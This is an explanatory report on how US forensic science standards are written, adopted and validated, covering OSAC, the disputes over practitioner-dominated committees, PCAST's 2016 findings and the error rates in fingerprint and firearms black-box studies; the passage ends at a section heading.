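This may affect what goes into the standards. A regulator could require a costly safeguard and give underfunded laboratories a deadline to pay for it. OSAC has to persuade laboratories, so it has a reason to leave out safeguards they cannot afford. For example, its subcommittee left out the proposal to keep fibre examiners from knowing certain facts.

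### How many laboratories use the standards

OSAC depends on laboratories to tell it which standards they have adopted. John Paul Jones, who manages OSAC for NIST, explains in *Tracking Implementation of Standards on the OSAC Registry* that this information is not readily available from public sources. NIST started collecting voluntary declarations in October 2019. OSAC now runs a survey every summer and asks each location to answer separately, so a state system with four laboratories should send four responses.

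For each standard, the survey that OSAC (2026) issued in July offers five answers:

- **Full implementation:** the organisation follows every requirement in the standard.
- **Partial implementation:** it follows some of them. It may lack money or staff for the rest, or may have decided to leave out a section.
- **Not yet implemented or undecided:** the standard applies to its work, but it has not started or has not made up its mind.
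- **Will not implement:** it does this kind of work and has chosen not to use the standard.
- **Not applicable:** it does not do this kind of work.

A laboratory can answer "partial" whether it is waiting for one instrument or has rejected the standard's most demanding section. Respondents can also give no answer for a standard.

More than 290 providers had reported adopting standards by September 2026, up from more than 240 in July 2025 (OSAC, 2025). This is hard to turn into a percentage because the total number of providers is uncertain. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (2023) counted 423 public crime laboratories, belonging to 326 separate laboratories and multi-laboratory systems. If all the adopters were among those 423, they would make up about 69 per cent of them. But OSAC also accepts responses from police fingerprint units, crime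 scene units, digital evidence laboratories and private providers. It says "thousands" of providers fall outside the official count but has no exact figure. If there are at least 2,000 of these, the adopters are at most about 12 per cent of all providers. The survey the commission had asked for was meant to fill this gap.

A provider can count as an adopter by implementing only part of one standard. The main figure in NIST's *OSAC Registry Implementation Survey* for both 2021 and 2022 is the number of providers that had fully or partly implemented at least one standard. It was 138 of 155 respondents in 2021, when the survey covered 46 standards, and 128 of 177 in 2022, although the survey then covered 95. This does not prove that adoption fell, because different laboratories may have answered each year. If the figure of 290 follows the same rule, it counts a laboratory that uses part of one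 standard the same as one that uses a hundred in full.

OSAC does not check the survey answers. Its instructions include no request for laboratory records or other evidence, and they do not mention inspections. A provider that reports adopting standards for the first time gets a certificate to display. The survey is therefore a reasonable way to find out which standards laboratories struggle with, but it is weak evidence of what examiners do in casework.

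In its first survey, OSAC (2021) promised to keep individual organisations' names and answers confidential. Providers can ask OSAC to name them on its website, but they don't have to. So a defence lawyer who wants to know whether the laboratory in a case follows the fibre guide will usually have to ask the laboratory.

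## Did forensic practitioners capture the standards they wrote?

Practitioners, the people whose work a standard governs, hold most of the votes on the committees that write American forensic standards. Critics have accused them of using those votes to protect their existing methods. This is an accusation of capture, which means that people control a body that ought to constrain them, and that its standards serve them at the expense of the body's stated purpose.

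Proving capture takes more than showing that practitioners held a majority. NIST gave them that majority on purpose, and they might use it well. Weak standards would be better evidence, but a committee can also write a weak standard because the research hasn't been done or because no member understands statistics. The strongest evidence would be a weak standard that benefits the people who voted for it, ideally with a record of them rejecting a stronger one. A strict standard can also benefit the people who voted for it if it keeps their competitors out of the market.

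### Who has the votes

When NIST designed OSAC, it planned for each subcommittee to have about 70 per cent practitioners, 20 per cent researchers and 10 per cent others. On a subcommittee of twenty, practitioners would have 14 votes, which is enough under OSAC's present two-thirds rule to send a draft forward even if the other six members all object.

The result was close to the plan, according to Kafadar, a statistician who had sat on OSAC's governing board and testified to a House committee in September 2019. *The Roles of Science and Statistics in Advancing Forensic Science and Standards* (Kafadar, 2019) put OSAC's membership at more than 550 people, about two-thirds of them forensic specialists and the rest other scientists, judges and lawyers. The governing board had the final say over the Registry at the time, and Kafadar counted at most three or four of its 18 members as being at "arm's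 length" from the field, meaning they were scientists with relevant expertise whose jobs and reputations did not depend on it.

Kafadar wanted a more even split between forensic representatives and outside scientists, especially on the governing board. Few outside researchers knew about the scientific problems in forensic work, so the committees might have to shrink until more of them came forward. Kafadar also complained that OSAC mostly approved standards based on past practice. Membership was only part of the reason, because OSAC could only accept or reject existing documents at the time.

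OSAC has since changed its rules, and statisticians, lawyers and human-factors experts have gained votes. It has also grown to more than 800 members, and nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown of them.

Membership lists for individual subcommittees suggest that practitioners still do most of the drafting. One example is bloodstain pattern analysis, in which examiners use the shape and position of bloodstains to try to work out how the blood got there. In January 2026, NIST's *Bloodstain Pattern Analysis Subcommittee* page listed 16 members, under titles that predated the October 2025 reorganisation. Eleven worked for police forces or government crime laboratories, and three appeared to work for private consultancies. The other two worked at universities, and one of them represented OSAC's statistics group.

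The same subcommittee had 18 members in August 2021, according to its chair's presentation, *Bloodstain Pattern Analysis Subcommittee* (Latham, 2021). Ten or eleven came from police or government crime laboratories, two from universities and one from a Department of Energy laboratory. The 2020 reforms clearly did not produce an even mix on this subcommittee, though two lists from one discipline cannot establish a trend.

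### Balanced on paper

The SDOs that publish the standards have rules to stop any one group from taking control. Under ANSI's rules, no single interest category should normally hold a majority of the seats on the voting committee, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. The Academy Standards Board (ASB) applies the one-third limit to all its committees.

In August 2026, ANSI reversed its approval of an ASB standard after a complaint that one group had dominated the committee (ANSI, 2026). The standard, ASB 155, sets minimum training for forensic document examiners, who study evidence such as handwriting and signatures. Andrew Sulner, a document examiner in New York, and six others had made the complaint in January 2024.

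Earlier standards required the equivalent of two years' full-time training but let trainees spread it over up to four years. Sulner (2026), in *Appeal of March 17, 2026 Decision of the Academy Standards Board (ASB)*, argued that the new standard abolished this part-time option for financial reasons. Examiners who had trained full-time in government laboratories often moved into private practice or took outside cases, where they competed with examiners who had trained part-time in the private sector. The government-trained examiners would gain if a national standard made part-time training look inadequate.

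Sulner listed the committee's 25 voting members with their jobs and interest categories. The committee's makeup looks very different when members are grouped by profession instead of by interest category.

| Interest category | Members | Current or retired document examiners |
|---|---|---|
| User, government | 7 | 7 |
| User, non-government | 6 | 6 |
| General interest | 5 | 5 |
| Academics and researchers | 4 | 1 |
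| Producer | 2 | 0 |
| Jurisprudence and criminal justice | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 19 |

The largest category had seven of the 25 members (28 per cent), so the committee met the one-third limit. But 19 members (76 per cent) were current or retired document examiners, including everyone in the "general interest" category. A new standard needed 17 votes, and Sulner placed exactly 17 members in the full-time group.

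Sulner's list calls for some caution because he holds a certification associated with the part-time camp and compiled the list from his own knowledge. The Academy Standards Board (2026) replied that it had never asked applicants how they trained and could not confirm his groupings. It also denied that the standard ruled out longer programmes, since the text set no maximum length and gave the example of a three-year programme that could run to four and a half years. It added that most of the seats it had filled since 2018 had gone to academics, producers and lawyers. The producers on Sulner's list were not examiners, but they were sales representatives of two companies that sell equipment to document examiners, so they were hardly independent of the field.

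ANSI reversed the approval because ASB could produce no record that anyone had investigated the written complaint, as the rules required. It did not decide whether anyone had dominated the committee. It rejected Sulner's claim that ASB had not done enough to recruit members, and left open whether the interest categories suited a training standard. It also reminded ASB that one group can dominate even a numerically balanced committee. ASB has 15 committees like this one, and its chair announced in *ASB – Decision of an ANSI Appeal* (Anderson, 2026) that ASB would reassess how it checks balance and dominance more broadly.

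This dispute shows that a committee can satisfy a balance rule while one profession holds three-quarters of the votes. It is not evidence that practitioners overrode outsiders, because both sides were practitioners.

### The charge of vacuous standards

In *Vacuous standards*, Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan (2020), three academics working in forensic data science, statistics and biomedical engineering, criticized the content of the standards. They called a standard vacuous if it had few requirements, most of them vague and easy to meet. A laboratory could comply fully with such a standard and still produce results that were not scientifically valid.

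They thought a vacuous standard was worse than none. Under the Daubert test, judges can consider whether a technique has been validated and whether standards control it. An examiner could therefore cite a vacuous standard in court, and the judge might check only that it existed.

Their two examples were ASB standards for bloodstain work that had begun as OSAC drafts. ASB 030, on quality assurance, required laboratories to have written procedures but left their content almost entirely to each laboratory. They considered ASB 072 more serious because it was supposed to govern validation. OSAC had asked for comments on whether to add the two standards to the Registry, and the paper developed from the responses. The paper did not present the two standards as a representative sample.

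They proposed eight requirements for any forensic validation standard. They drew these from a 2016 report by the President's science advisers and from official guidance in England and Wales and in Australia and New Zealand. In plain terms, the requirements are:

1. Laboratories must validate a method before they use it to produce results that might go to court.
2. They must validate the whole method, since testing its parts separately is not enough.
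3. The test samples must reflect the conditions of the case. A study of blood dripped onto smooth tiles, for instance, might reveal little about blood thrown onto a carpet.
4. The study must include enough trials to support the performance that the laboratory claims.
5. If the result depends on who applies the method, the study must test that person's use of it.
6. If the result does not depend on the person as long as they follow a protocol, the laboratory must test whether they can follow it.
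7. Examiners must have no way of knowing or guessing the right answers, or how many of the samples belong to each type.
8. The laboratory must fix the pass mark in advance and keep it from the examiners.

Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan judged that ASB 072 met none of the eight requirements. It had a clause equivalent to the first, but exceptions followed immediately, and in their view a requirement cannot have exceptions. That is a severe test, because many rules that people obey have exceptions, and the force of this one would depend on how wide its exceptions were. A more generous assessment might give the standard partial credit for the first requirement, but it would still fail the other seven.

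The critics chose the eight criteria and also judged the standard against them, so they could have picked criteria that it was bound to fail. But most of the eight are ordinary precautions in any field that runs experiments. For example, a validation study would be hard to defend if the examiners knew the answers, or if the laboratory chose the pass mark after seeing the results.

Public comment did little to strengthen ASB 072. The Academy Standards Board's *ASB Standard 072 Final Resolution* lists two comments from a ballot dated 26 September 2018, both requests for definitions of terms, including "sensitivity" (how often a method detects what is there) and "specificity" (how often it correctly finds nothing). ASB added definitions of both terms. Neither comment addressed how many trials a laboratory should run or whether examiners should know the answers. In 2023, the Innocence Project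 published its *Forensic Standards Commenting Handbook* to improve the comments that standards bodies receive, using advice from a survey of OSAC and SDO members.

### Why ten trials are not enough

Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan illustrated their fourth requirement with a method that gives only positive or negative results. A laboratory that tests the method on 1,000 truly negative samples and gets 100 false positives can reasonably claim a false positive rate of about 10 per cent. A laboratory that gets one false positive from ten such samples observes the same rate but cannot reasonably make that claim.

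A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how large the difference is. Roughly speaking, the interval contains every true error rate that would not make the observed result very surprising. For one error in ten trials, the lower end is the rate *p* at which a laboratory would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or more errors:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one error or none:

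(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.45

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 45 per cent. For 100 errors in 1,000 trials, the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

A laboratory that gets all ten samples right could report that it found no errors, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31 per cent. If ASB 072 sets no requirement for the number of trials, as its critics found, a laboratory could run ten and accurately claim to have followed a published validation standard.

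### What happened to the bloodstain standards

The Academy Standards Board (ASB) has not yet replaced the standard, and in July 2026 its *ANSI/ASB Standard 072* (2019) page still offered the first edition as the published version. A second edition is in preparation, and NIST's *Standard for the Validation of Procedures in Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* entry lists it as "072-2x", with no year yet. Revision of the quality assurance standard is further along. ASB invited comments on changes to the draft second edition until 6 July 2026, according to its *ASB Standard 030* page.

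Critics cited these two standards as evidence that OSAC's process had gone wrong, but OSAC has so far not endorsed the first edition of either by adding it to the Registry. Both were missing in August 2021, two years after publication, and still missing from the bloodstain subcommittee's list in January 2026. By then OSAC had approved eight other bloodstain documents, so it had not simply neglected the field. It might have left the two out because of the critics' objections, or because it expected better editions.

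Judging by their titles, though, none of the eight approved documents is a validation standard. They cover training, mentoring, certification, proficiency tests, operating procedures, terminology, the review of reports and the general method of analysis. The document on method, *Standard for Methodology for Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* (2022), is still an OSAC draft. OSAC submitted it to a review panel that included human-factors, quality and legal experts. ASB was taking comments on its own version until 12 October 2026, according to its *ASB Standard 205* page. It had not yet published a standard for the method, seven years after publishing one for validating bloodstain procedures.

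### Does agreement make a standard sound?

Mohammed, McKiel and colleagues (2021) defended ASB's process in *Response to vacuous standards subversion of the OSAC standards development process*. They described how ASB develops the documents it receives from OSAC and held that consensus "results in more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards".

A consensus process does have advantages. People who will have to use the standard can review the draft, the committee has to answer objections, and the losing side can appeal. Sulner's case shows that an appeal can succeed even after the SDO's own appeal panel has upheld the decision.

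The critics, Morrison, Neumann and colleagues (2021), replied in *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* that none of this had any bearing on whether ASB 072 was fit for purpose, and that the defence had not addressed any of their objections to the standard's content. They also thought the argument ran backwards, because scientists come to agree on a method when it performs well in tests, and their agreement does not make it perform well. Fingerprint examiners once agreed that their method had an error rate of zero, and the Mayfield case proved them wrong.

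Eleven people signed the reply, up from three for the original paper. They included William Thompson, who had chaired OSAC's human factors committee, and a document examiner from Canada's border agency, so at least some of the critics knew the field. Some readers had taken the paper as an attack on OSAC, and the signers stressed that they supported OSAC and its goal.

The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Anyone defending the content of ASB 072 could have cited the clauses on sample size or on hiding the answers from examiners, but according to the critics, nobody did.

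They were less certain about the cause. In 2020 they wrote that vacuous standards "appear to be designed to" let laboratories continue with poor practice, but added that the result would be the same even if nobody intended it. In 2021 they admitted that they did not know why the two standards had turned out badly. The committee might not have followed its procedures, the procedures might have been faulty, or there might have been some other reason. Capture is one possible explanation, but the evidence in the original paper did not justify the word "subversion" in its subtitle.

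### The case for practitioner majorities

NIST worried that practitioners would not accept standards from committees they did not dominate. This was reasonable because OSAC's standards are voluntary, so even an excellent standard may change nothing if examiners regard it as the work of hostile outsiders.

Practitioners also know how casework is done, including what condition samples arrive in, which instruments small laboratories own and which steps people skip when busy. A committee without practitioners could easily write a standard that nobody can follow. For example, an outside statistician might ask for a thousand trials on every kind of surface without realising how long it takes to make one realistic bloodstain.

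Practitioners' knowledge can be hard to tell apart from self-interest. The OSAC subcommittee on fibres declined to keep potentially biasing facts from examiners because some laboratories could not afford to. It may well have been right about the cost. But the decision also spared laboratories like its members' own some extra work, and an outsider reading the file would struggle to tell which consideration mattered more.

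### The defence lawyers' case against them

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers wrote to the director of NIST on 8 May 2014, when NIST was still choosing OSAC's first members. In the letter, *Functional Analysis of Subcommittee Composition and SAC/Sub Leadership* (2014), the association asked for committees with a much larger share of scientists from outside forensic work. Defence lawyers benefit when forensic evidence looks weaker, so the association had its own interest in the matter. But it based much of its case on medicine, where the National Academies had studied how doctors write treatment guidelines. Doctors in a specialty were more likely to recommend procedures in which their specialty took part, and a panel from a single specialty reached different conclusions from a mixed one.

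The association's main forensic example was the Scientific Working Group for fingerprints. For years the group told examiners they could attribute a print to one person "to the exclusion of all others". No experiment could support that claim, let alone a side-by-side comparison of two prints. The group dropped the phrase only after the 2009 report criticised it. The association concluded that outside scientists on the committee would have caught the mistake much earlier, and that practitioners were willing to accept correction from outsiders, contrary to what NIST feared.

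The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. The group gave up one phrase under pressure from a National Academy of Sciences report, which is much stronger pressure than a subcommittee vote. The concession was also small. According to the same letter, the group went on to call a coincidental match a "practical impossibility", which the lawyers regarded as the strongest wording that courts would still allow. Practitioners accepted a change of language, but that does not show they would accept an expensive change in how they work.

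The association also wanted a separate team to review the research on each method before anyone wrote a standard for it. Experts in research methods would dominate this team. Forensic practitioners would only advise it, because people who had already publicly declared the evidence good were unlikely to judge it neutrally. The working groups had replied to the 2009 report, and according to the association, every group whose reply it reviewed concluded that the scientific support for its own field was strong. The firearms group cited ninety years of testing, and the bloodstain group cited a literature more than a hundred years old.

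The association offered two National Research Council committees on DNA evidence as a positive model. Geneticists, statisticians and other outside scientists outnumbered forensic experts on both. Their work clarified the statistics of DNA matches, made declaring a match less subjective and led to better quality controls. The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect because DNA analysis came out of academic biology, which gave the outside scientists a large body of research to work with. The same people on a bite mark committee would still have lacked the necessary studies, although they might have refused to write as if those studies existed.

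Kafadar gave Congress an example in which the problem was clearly a lack of expertise. The FBI used to compare the lead in crime-scene bullets with the lead in a suspect's bullets by measuring seven trace elements. It let chemists devise the statistical method for drawing conclusions from the measurements, without involving any statisticians. In 2004 a National Academies committee, on which Kafadar served, reported that matching bullets need not have come from the same box and might have come from any of perhaps thousands. The FBI then stopped using the technique. The chemists could have made this error without a selfish motive, and a couple of statisticians might have been enough to correct it.

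NIST wanted practitioner majorities mainly for the sake of adoption, but neither side has much evidence about adoption. A proper comparison would need similar standards from different kinds of committees, and figures for how many laboratories followed each. OSAC's adoption survey is too weak to support that comparison.

The association made one prediction that held up well. It warned that flawed drafts would clog the system if outside scientists sat only on the upper committees, which could approve or reject a document but not rewrite it. NIST gave much the same reason when it moved its statistical and human-factors experts onto the drafting subcommittees in 2020, though it did not give them the majority the association had wanted.

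### How far the evidence goes

The committee lists and Kafadar's figures show that practitioners have had enough votes to control many of the drafting committees. Rules meant to ensure balance did not prevent this, because they count interest categories and one profession can fill several of them.

There is good evidence that the two bloodstain standards have weak content, but little evidence about the rest. Two cases cannot show whether vacuous standards are common or rare, especially since the critics did not choose them at random. OSAC's Registry now holds 262 standards, and neither of the two was on it when NIST last listed its bloodstain documents.

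The claim that the standards were weak because weak standards served the voters' interests is mostly inference. A lax validation standard saves laboratories money and gives examiners something to cite in court, so practitioners had a reason to prefer one. But the 2018 comment log contains no proposal for a stronger standard that they could have rejected. The fibre subcommittee did reject a stronger proposal, but the reason it gave may have been sincere. In the document examiners' dispute, someone explicitly alleged a financial motive, and ANSI made no finding on the allegation.

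Researchers could settle much of this at modest cost. They could draw a random sample of standards from the Registry and have reviewers score them against criteria published in advance, without knowing which committee wrote each one. They could then check whether committees with more arm's-length members produced more demanding standards. They could also read the comment logs to see who asked for stronger requirements and how the committees replied. Until someone does that, the record supports the charge that practitioners controlled the standards and that the work was poor in a few places, but not that practitioners deliberately bent the standards to suit themselves.

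## Who tested whether the methods work, and did courts act on the results?

A committee can write a careful standard for comparing bullets without knowing how often examiners who follow it get the right answer. To find out, someone has to test examiners on bullets from known guns. Writing standards and testing methods are separate jobs in both forensic science and AI evaluation, and the bodies described so far mostly wrote standards.

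In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what else science could do to make forensic evidence valid. The council reviewed more than 2,000 papers and published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* in September 2016. The report covered only methods that compare features of two samples, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets.

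### What PCAST asked of a method

PCAST's main test was "foundational validity". A method passes if experiments have measured how repeatable (the same examiner gives the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners give the same answer) and accurate it is, and found all three good enough for its intended use. PCAST separately asked about "validity as applied", meaning whether the examiner in a particular case could use the method reliably, did so, and reported the result without exaggeration.

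When a method has fixed steps, as in reading a DNA profile from one person, researchers can test each step. An examiner comparing fingerprints relies on judgement, which is much harder to split into steps that can be tested. PCAST therefore wanted more than one "black-box study" of each method that relies on judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the mistakes without considering how the examiners reached their answers. PCAST held that experience, accreditation, certification and standardised protocols could not replace this evidence.

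| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Researchers had tested each step |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid only for some software, within limits | Tests covered up to three people, with the smallest contributor supplying at least 20 per cent of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Valid, with a substantial error rate | False matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
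| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | One suitable study, with an estimated 1 false match in 66 |
| Footwear, matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | False matches typically above 10 per cent |
| Hair under a microscope | Not shown to be valid | DNA tests contradicted 9 of 80 FBI associations |

PCAST reviewed the Justice Department's case for hair comparison but did not evaluate that method as fully as the other six. It thought bite-mark analysis was so unlikely to become valid that it advised against spending much money on it.

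The verdict on firearms did not mean that examiners were usually wrong. Many earlier studies had reported almost no errors, but they used a "closed set", in which every questioned item had a match somewhere in the test. An examiner could do well by picking the closest candidate, but in a real case the right gun may be missing, and the same approach would then produce a false match. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that closed-set studies had understated the rate of these false positives by more than 100-fold.

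### The Justice Department and the prosecutors object

The Justice Department criticised the report on the day it came out, saying that PCAST had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet the council's own criteria. PCAST asked the department and others to name them. Twenty-six parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already reviewed. None of the parties identified another suitable black-box study of firearms. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no further studies for the council to consider.

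Some of the replies came from the OSAC subcommittees that draft standards. The fingerprint subcommittee agreed that black-box studies were necessary, but feared they would take money from research into how examiners make decisions. The subcommittee responsible for hair admitted that nobody knew the error rate for microscopic hair comparison, but did not think this made the discipline "any less scientific". PCAST replied that the unknown error rate was the central issue.

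The National District Attorneys Association (2016) sent Obama its objections in a letter that November. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) reports the association's argument that these methods combined science with technical and specialised knowledge, so courts need not hold them to the standard of scientific validity. That position is awkward for prosecutors because their witnesses present the same methods to juries as forensic science.

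An association of crime laboratories called PCAST's membership "imbalanced and inexperienced". Koehler saw nothing in the members' backgrounds to support a charge of bias. But the council's senior advisers were judges, lawyers and statisticians, and none was a practising examiner. They included Harry Edwards, who had co-chaired the 2009 committee, and Jed Rakoff, the judge who had briefly resigned from the national commission. Critics could reasonably say that reformers were well represented, although the advisers did not write or endorse the findings and PCAST also consulted scientists at the FBI Laboratory.

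The Justice Department issued a longer rejection on 13 January 2021 in *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors on Science*, which gives three reasons. The department held that examiners' work is not measurement science, because they compare features by eye and report the result in words. It denied that a method has to meet all of PCAST's experimental criteria to count as validated. It also said that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

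The first reason is weak, because researchers can count wrong answers whether or not the examiner measured anything. The second is more reasonable, since scientists do validate methods in different ways and PCAST had to choose where to draw the line. But PCAST had told earlier critics that none of them had proposed another way to establish the accuracy of a method that depends on judgement, and that reply still applies. The third reason is correct, as later studies confirmed, but it supports testing individual examiners and different kinds of evidence and doesn't justify testimony without any error rate. The Innocence Project (2021) wrote to the department's acting leaders three weeks later to object that the statement rejected PCAST's scientific principles.

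### What the fingerprint studies found

The FBI had commissioned research on fingerprint examiners after the Mayfield error. It published the main study with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, as *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the test hard, the researchers found the non-matching prints by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for close lookalikes, the same kind of search that the Mayfield error began with.

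Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1 per cent. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5 per cent of pairs from the same finger. Eighty-five per cent of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65 per cent said they were not aware of having made one since their training.

No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. Laboratories usually had a second examiner verify a match, but the verifier often knew what the first had decided.

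In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues repeated the exercise using the FBI's newer and larger database. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. They declared a false match in 0.2 per cent of responses to prints from different fingers, so the larger database had not noticeably raised the rate. A single participant made most of the false matches. The average error rate can therefore be low even when one examiner is unreliable, which matters to a defendant whose case depends on that examiner.

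The examiners in both studies knew they were taking a test, and most of those in the 2011 study were volunteers. Neither study measured the whole laboratory process, which may include further checks. The rates could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary casework.

### What the firearms studies found

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the largest recent study of firearms examiners, run by three scientists at the FBI Laboratory. In the study, 173 volunteers from 41 states made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Each comparison was between one questioned item and two items fired from a known gun. The test was open-set, so many of the questioned items had no match. The researchers excluded FBI examiners to avoid a conflict of interest, though the FBI still had a stake in the outcome.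 They chose guns and steel ammunition they expected to make the comparisons difficult.

When the bullets came from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match in 20 of 2,842 comparisons, or 0.7 per cent. For cartridge cases the figure was 26 of 2,835, or 0.9 per cent. About 80 per cent of examiners made no errors with bullets, and a similar share made none with cartridge cases. Some did far worse, including one who wrongly matched 4 of 18 pairs of bullets from different guns. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that gave each examiner a separate error rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average examiner's rate of false bullet matches was roughly 0.3 to 1.4 per cent.

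In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), university researchers Guyll, Madon and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from guns that had been in general circulation. The examiners made five false matches and missed one match in 1,811 comparisons.

Firearms analysis failed PCAST's test in 2016 partly because only one suitable study existed. These two studies make that objection much weaker. But examiners in all three studies often gave neither a right nor a wrong answer, and researchers disagree about how to treat those responses.

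### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who cannot tell whether two bullets came from the same gun can answer "inconclusive". In Monson and colleagues' study, examiners did this in 1,861 of the 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They correctly said that the guns were different in 961, and made 20 false matches. Those same answers give three very different error rates:

- If inconclusive answers count as right, the rate is 20 ÷ 2,842, or 0.7 per cent.
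- If researchers leave them out, it is 20 ÷ (20 + 961), or 2.0 per cent.
- If they count as wrong, it is (20 + 1,861) ÷ 2,842, or 66 per cent.

The same calculation for other groups of comparisons shows how much the result depends on the number of inconclusive answers. The figures below are for samples from different sources. The fingerprint figures exclude prints that examiners rejected as unsuitable for comparison.

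| Study | Inconclusive counted as right | Left out | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36% |
| Hicklin and colleagues, fingerprints | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its false match rate. In the firearms study it relied on, examiners declared a false match in 1.0 per cent of the comparisons, correctly ruled out a match in 65 per cent, and gave an inconclusive answer in the other 34 per cent. Without the inconclusive answers, there was one false match for every 65 correct exclusions, which gives PCAST's figure of 1 in 66.

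Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be an error because it makes no claim about where the bullet came from. Bullets get crushed, corroded or covered in dirt, and some never carried enough marks to compare. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" in such cases is behaving better than one who guesses. In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) also defend inconclusive answers, using decision theory to argue that declining to decide can be the best choice when a false match would do great harm.

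Critics reply that researchers who keep inconclusive answers in the total are in effect counting them as correct. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, made this criticism of a study of handwriting examiners, where leaving out the inconclusive answers raised the false positive rate from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent. *How to make better forensic decisions* points out that examiners use the inconclusive option for the hardest comparisons, so their remaining answers make them look more accurate than they would be if they had to decide every time.

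An examiner who wants a good score on a test also has a reason to play safe by answering "inconclusive". The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to deal with this by mixing mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work without telling them which cases are mock. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that examiners still answered "inconclusive" in 40 per cent of these comparisons, and in 74 per cent of those where the guns were different. Playing safe in a known test therefore cannot be the only reason examiners give that answer. Laboratory policy is another reason, since 7 per cent of the examiners in Monson and colleagues' study worked under rules against excluding a gun on the basis of fine marks alone.

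Both extremes are poor summaries. A rate of 66 per cent suggests that examiners falsely accuse people most of the time, which they do not. A rate of 0.7 per cent leaves out that they recognised bullets from different guns only about a third of the time. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund and colleagues, all NIST staff, describe a hypothetical method that always answers "inconclusive". It never makes an error, but it is useless. They recommended that researchers publish how often examiners gave each answer, separately for same-source and different-source samples.

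With those figures, anyone can calculate how strongly an answer supports a match. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the chance of getting that answer if the samples share a source divided by the chance of getting it if they do not. Monson and colleagues' examiners declared a match for 76.6 per cent of bullets from the same gun and 0.7 per cent of bullets from different guns, a ratio of about 109. A declared match should therefore multiply the odds that the bullets came from the same gun by about 109. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability becomes about 99 per cent. If they were 1 to 100, because the police had little other reason to suspect this gun, it becomes only about 52 per cent.

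Inconclusive answers also carry information. In Guyll and colleagues' study, examiners gave them for 6.5 per cent of cartridge cases from the same gun and 35.9 per cent of those from different guns. The ratio of these rates is about 0.18, so if the chance that the gun was the same was 50 per cent beforehand, an inconclusive answer lowers it to about 15 per cent. Guyll and colleagues concluded that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence because such results tend to favour the defendant.

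These ratios are averages for volunteers working on the researchers' samples. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises researchers for using such samples to make claims about a whole discipline. Guyll and colleagues' own results show the risk, since an inconclusive answer raised the odds that the guns were different about 3-fold for one model of pistol and 56-fold for another.

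### The proposal to check methods before listing standards

On 12 September 2016, shortly before PCAST reported, the National Commission on Forensic Science tried to connect testing to standards. It recommended that the Attorney General encourage NIST to set up a unit to evaluate the technical merit of forensic methods and publish the results. OSAC's leaders would then put forward standards only for methods whose merit NIST had established. Under that rule, a committee could not have added a bite mark standard to the Registry, however well written, without evidence that bite mark comparison works.

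PCAST similarly recommended that NIST publish a yearly evaluation of important methods, with advice from scientists outside forensic work, and that Congress provide $4 million for this. It also proposed that a committee of outside measurement scientists and statisticians publicly approve or reject every OSAC standard.

The Attorney General never answered the commission's proposal. The Department of Justice's *Reflecting Back—Looking Toward the Future* lists a response as due by April 2017, the month the commission's charter expired. OSAC's approval procedure still does not require a finding of merit from NIST.

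PCAST reported in January 2017 that NIST planned to evaluate forensic methods if its budget allowed. NIST called these evaluations scientific foundation reviews and published its first draft review, on DNA mixtures, in June 2021. In it, NIST concluded that outsiders did not have enough public data to judge how reliable laboratories' methods were.

NIST's review of bite mark analysis, completed in March 2023, was more damning. It found that the evidence did not support any of the method's three assumptions: that people's front teeth differ enough to tell individuals apart, that skin records those differences accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks correctly. NIST's reviews gather the evidence in one place for judges and lawyers, but laboratories and courts do not have to follow them.

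### What judges are supposed to check

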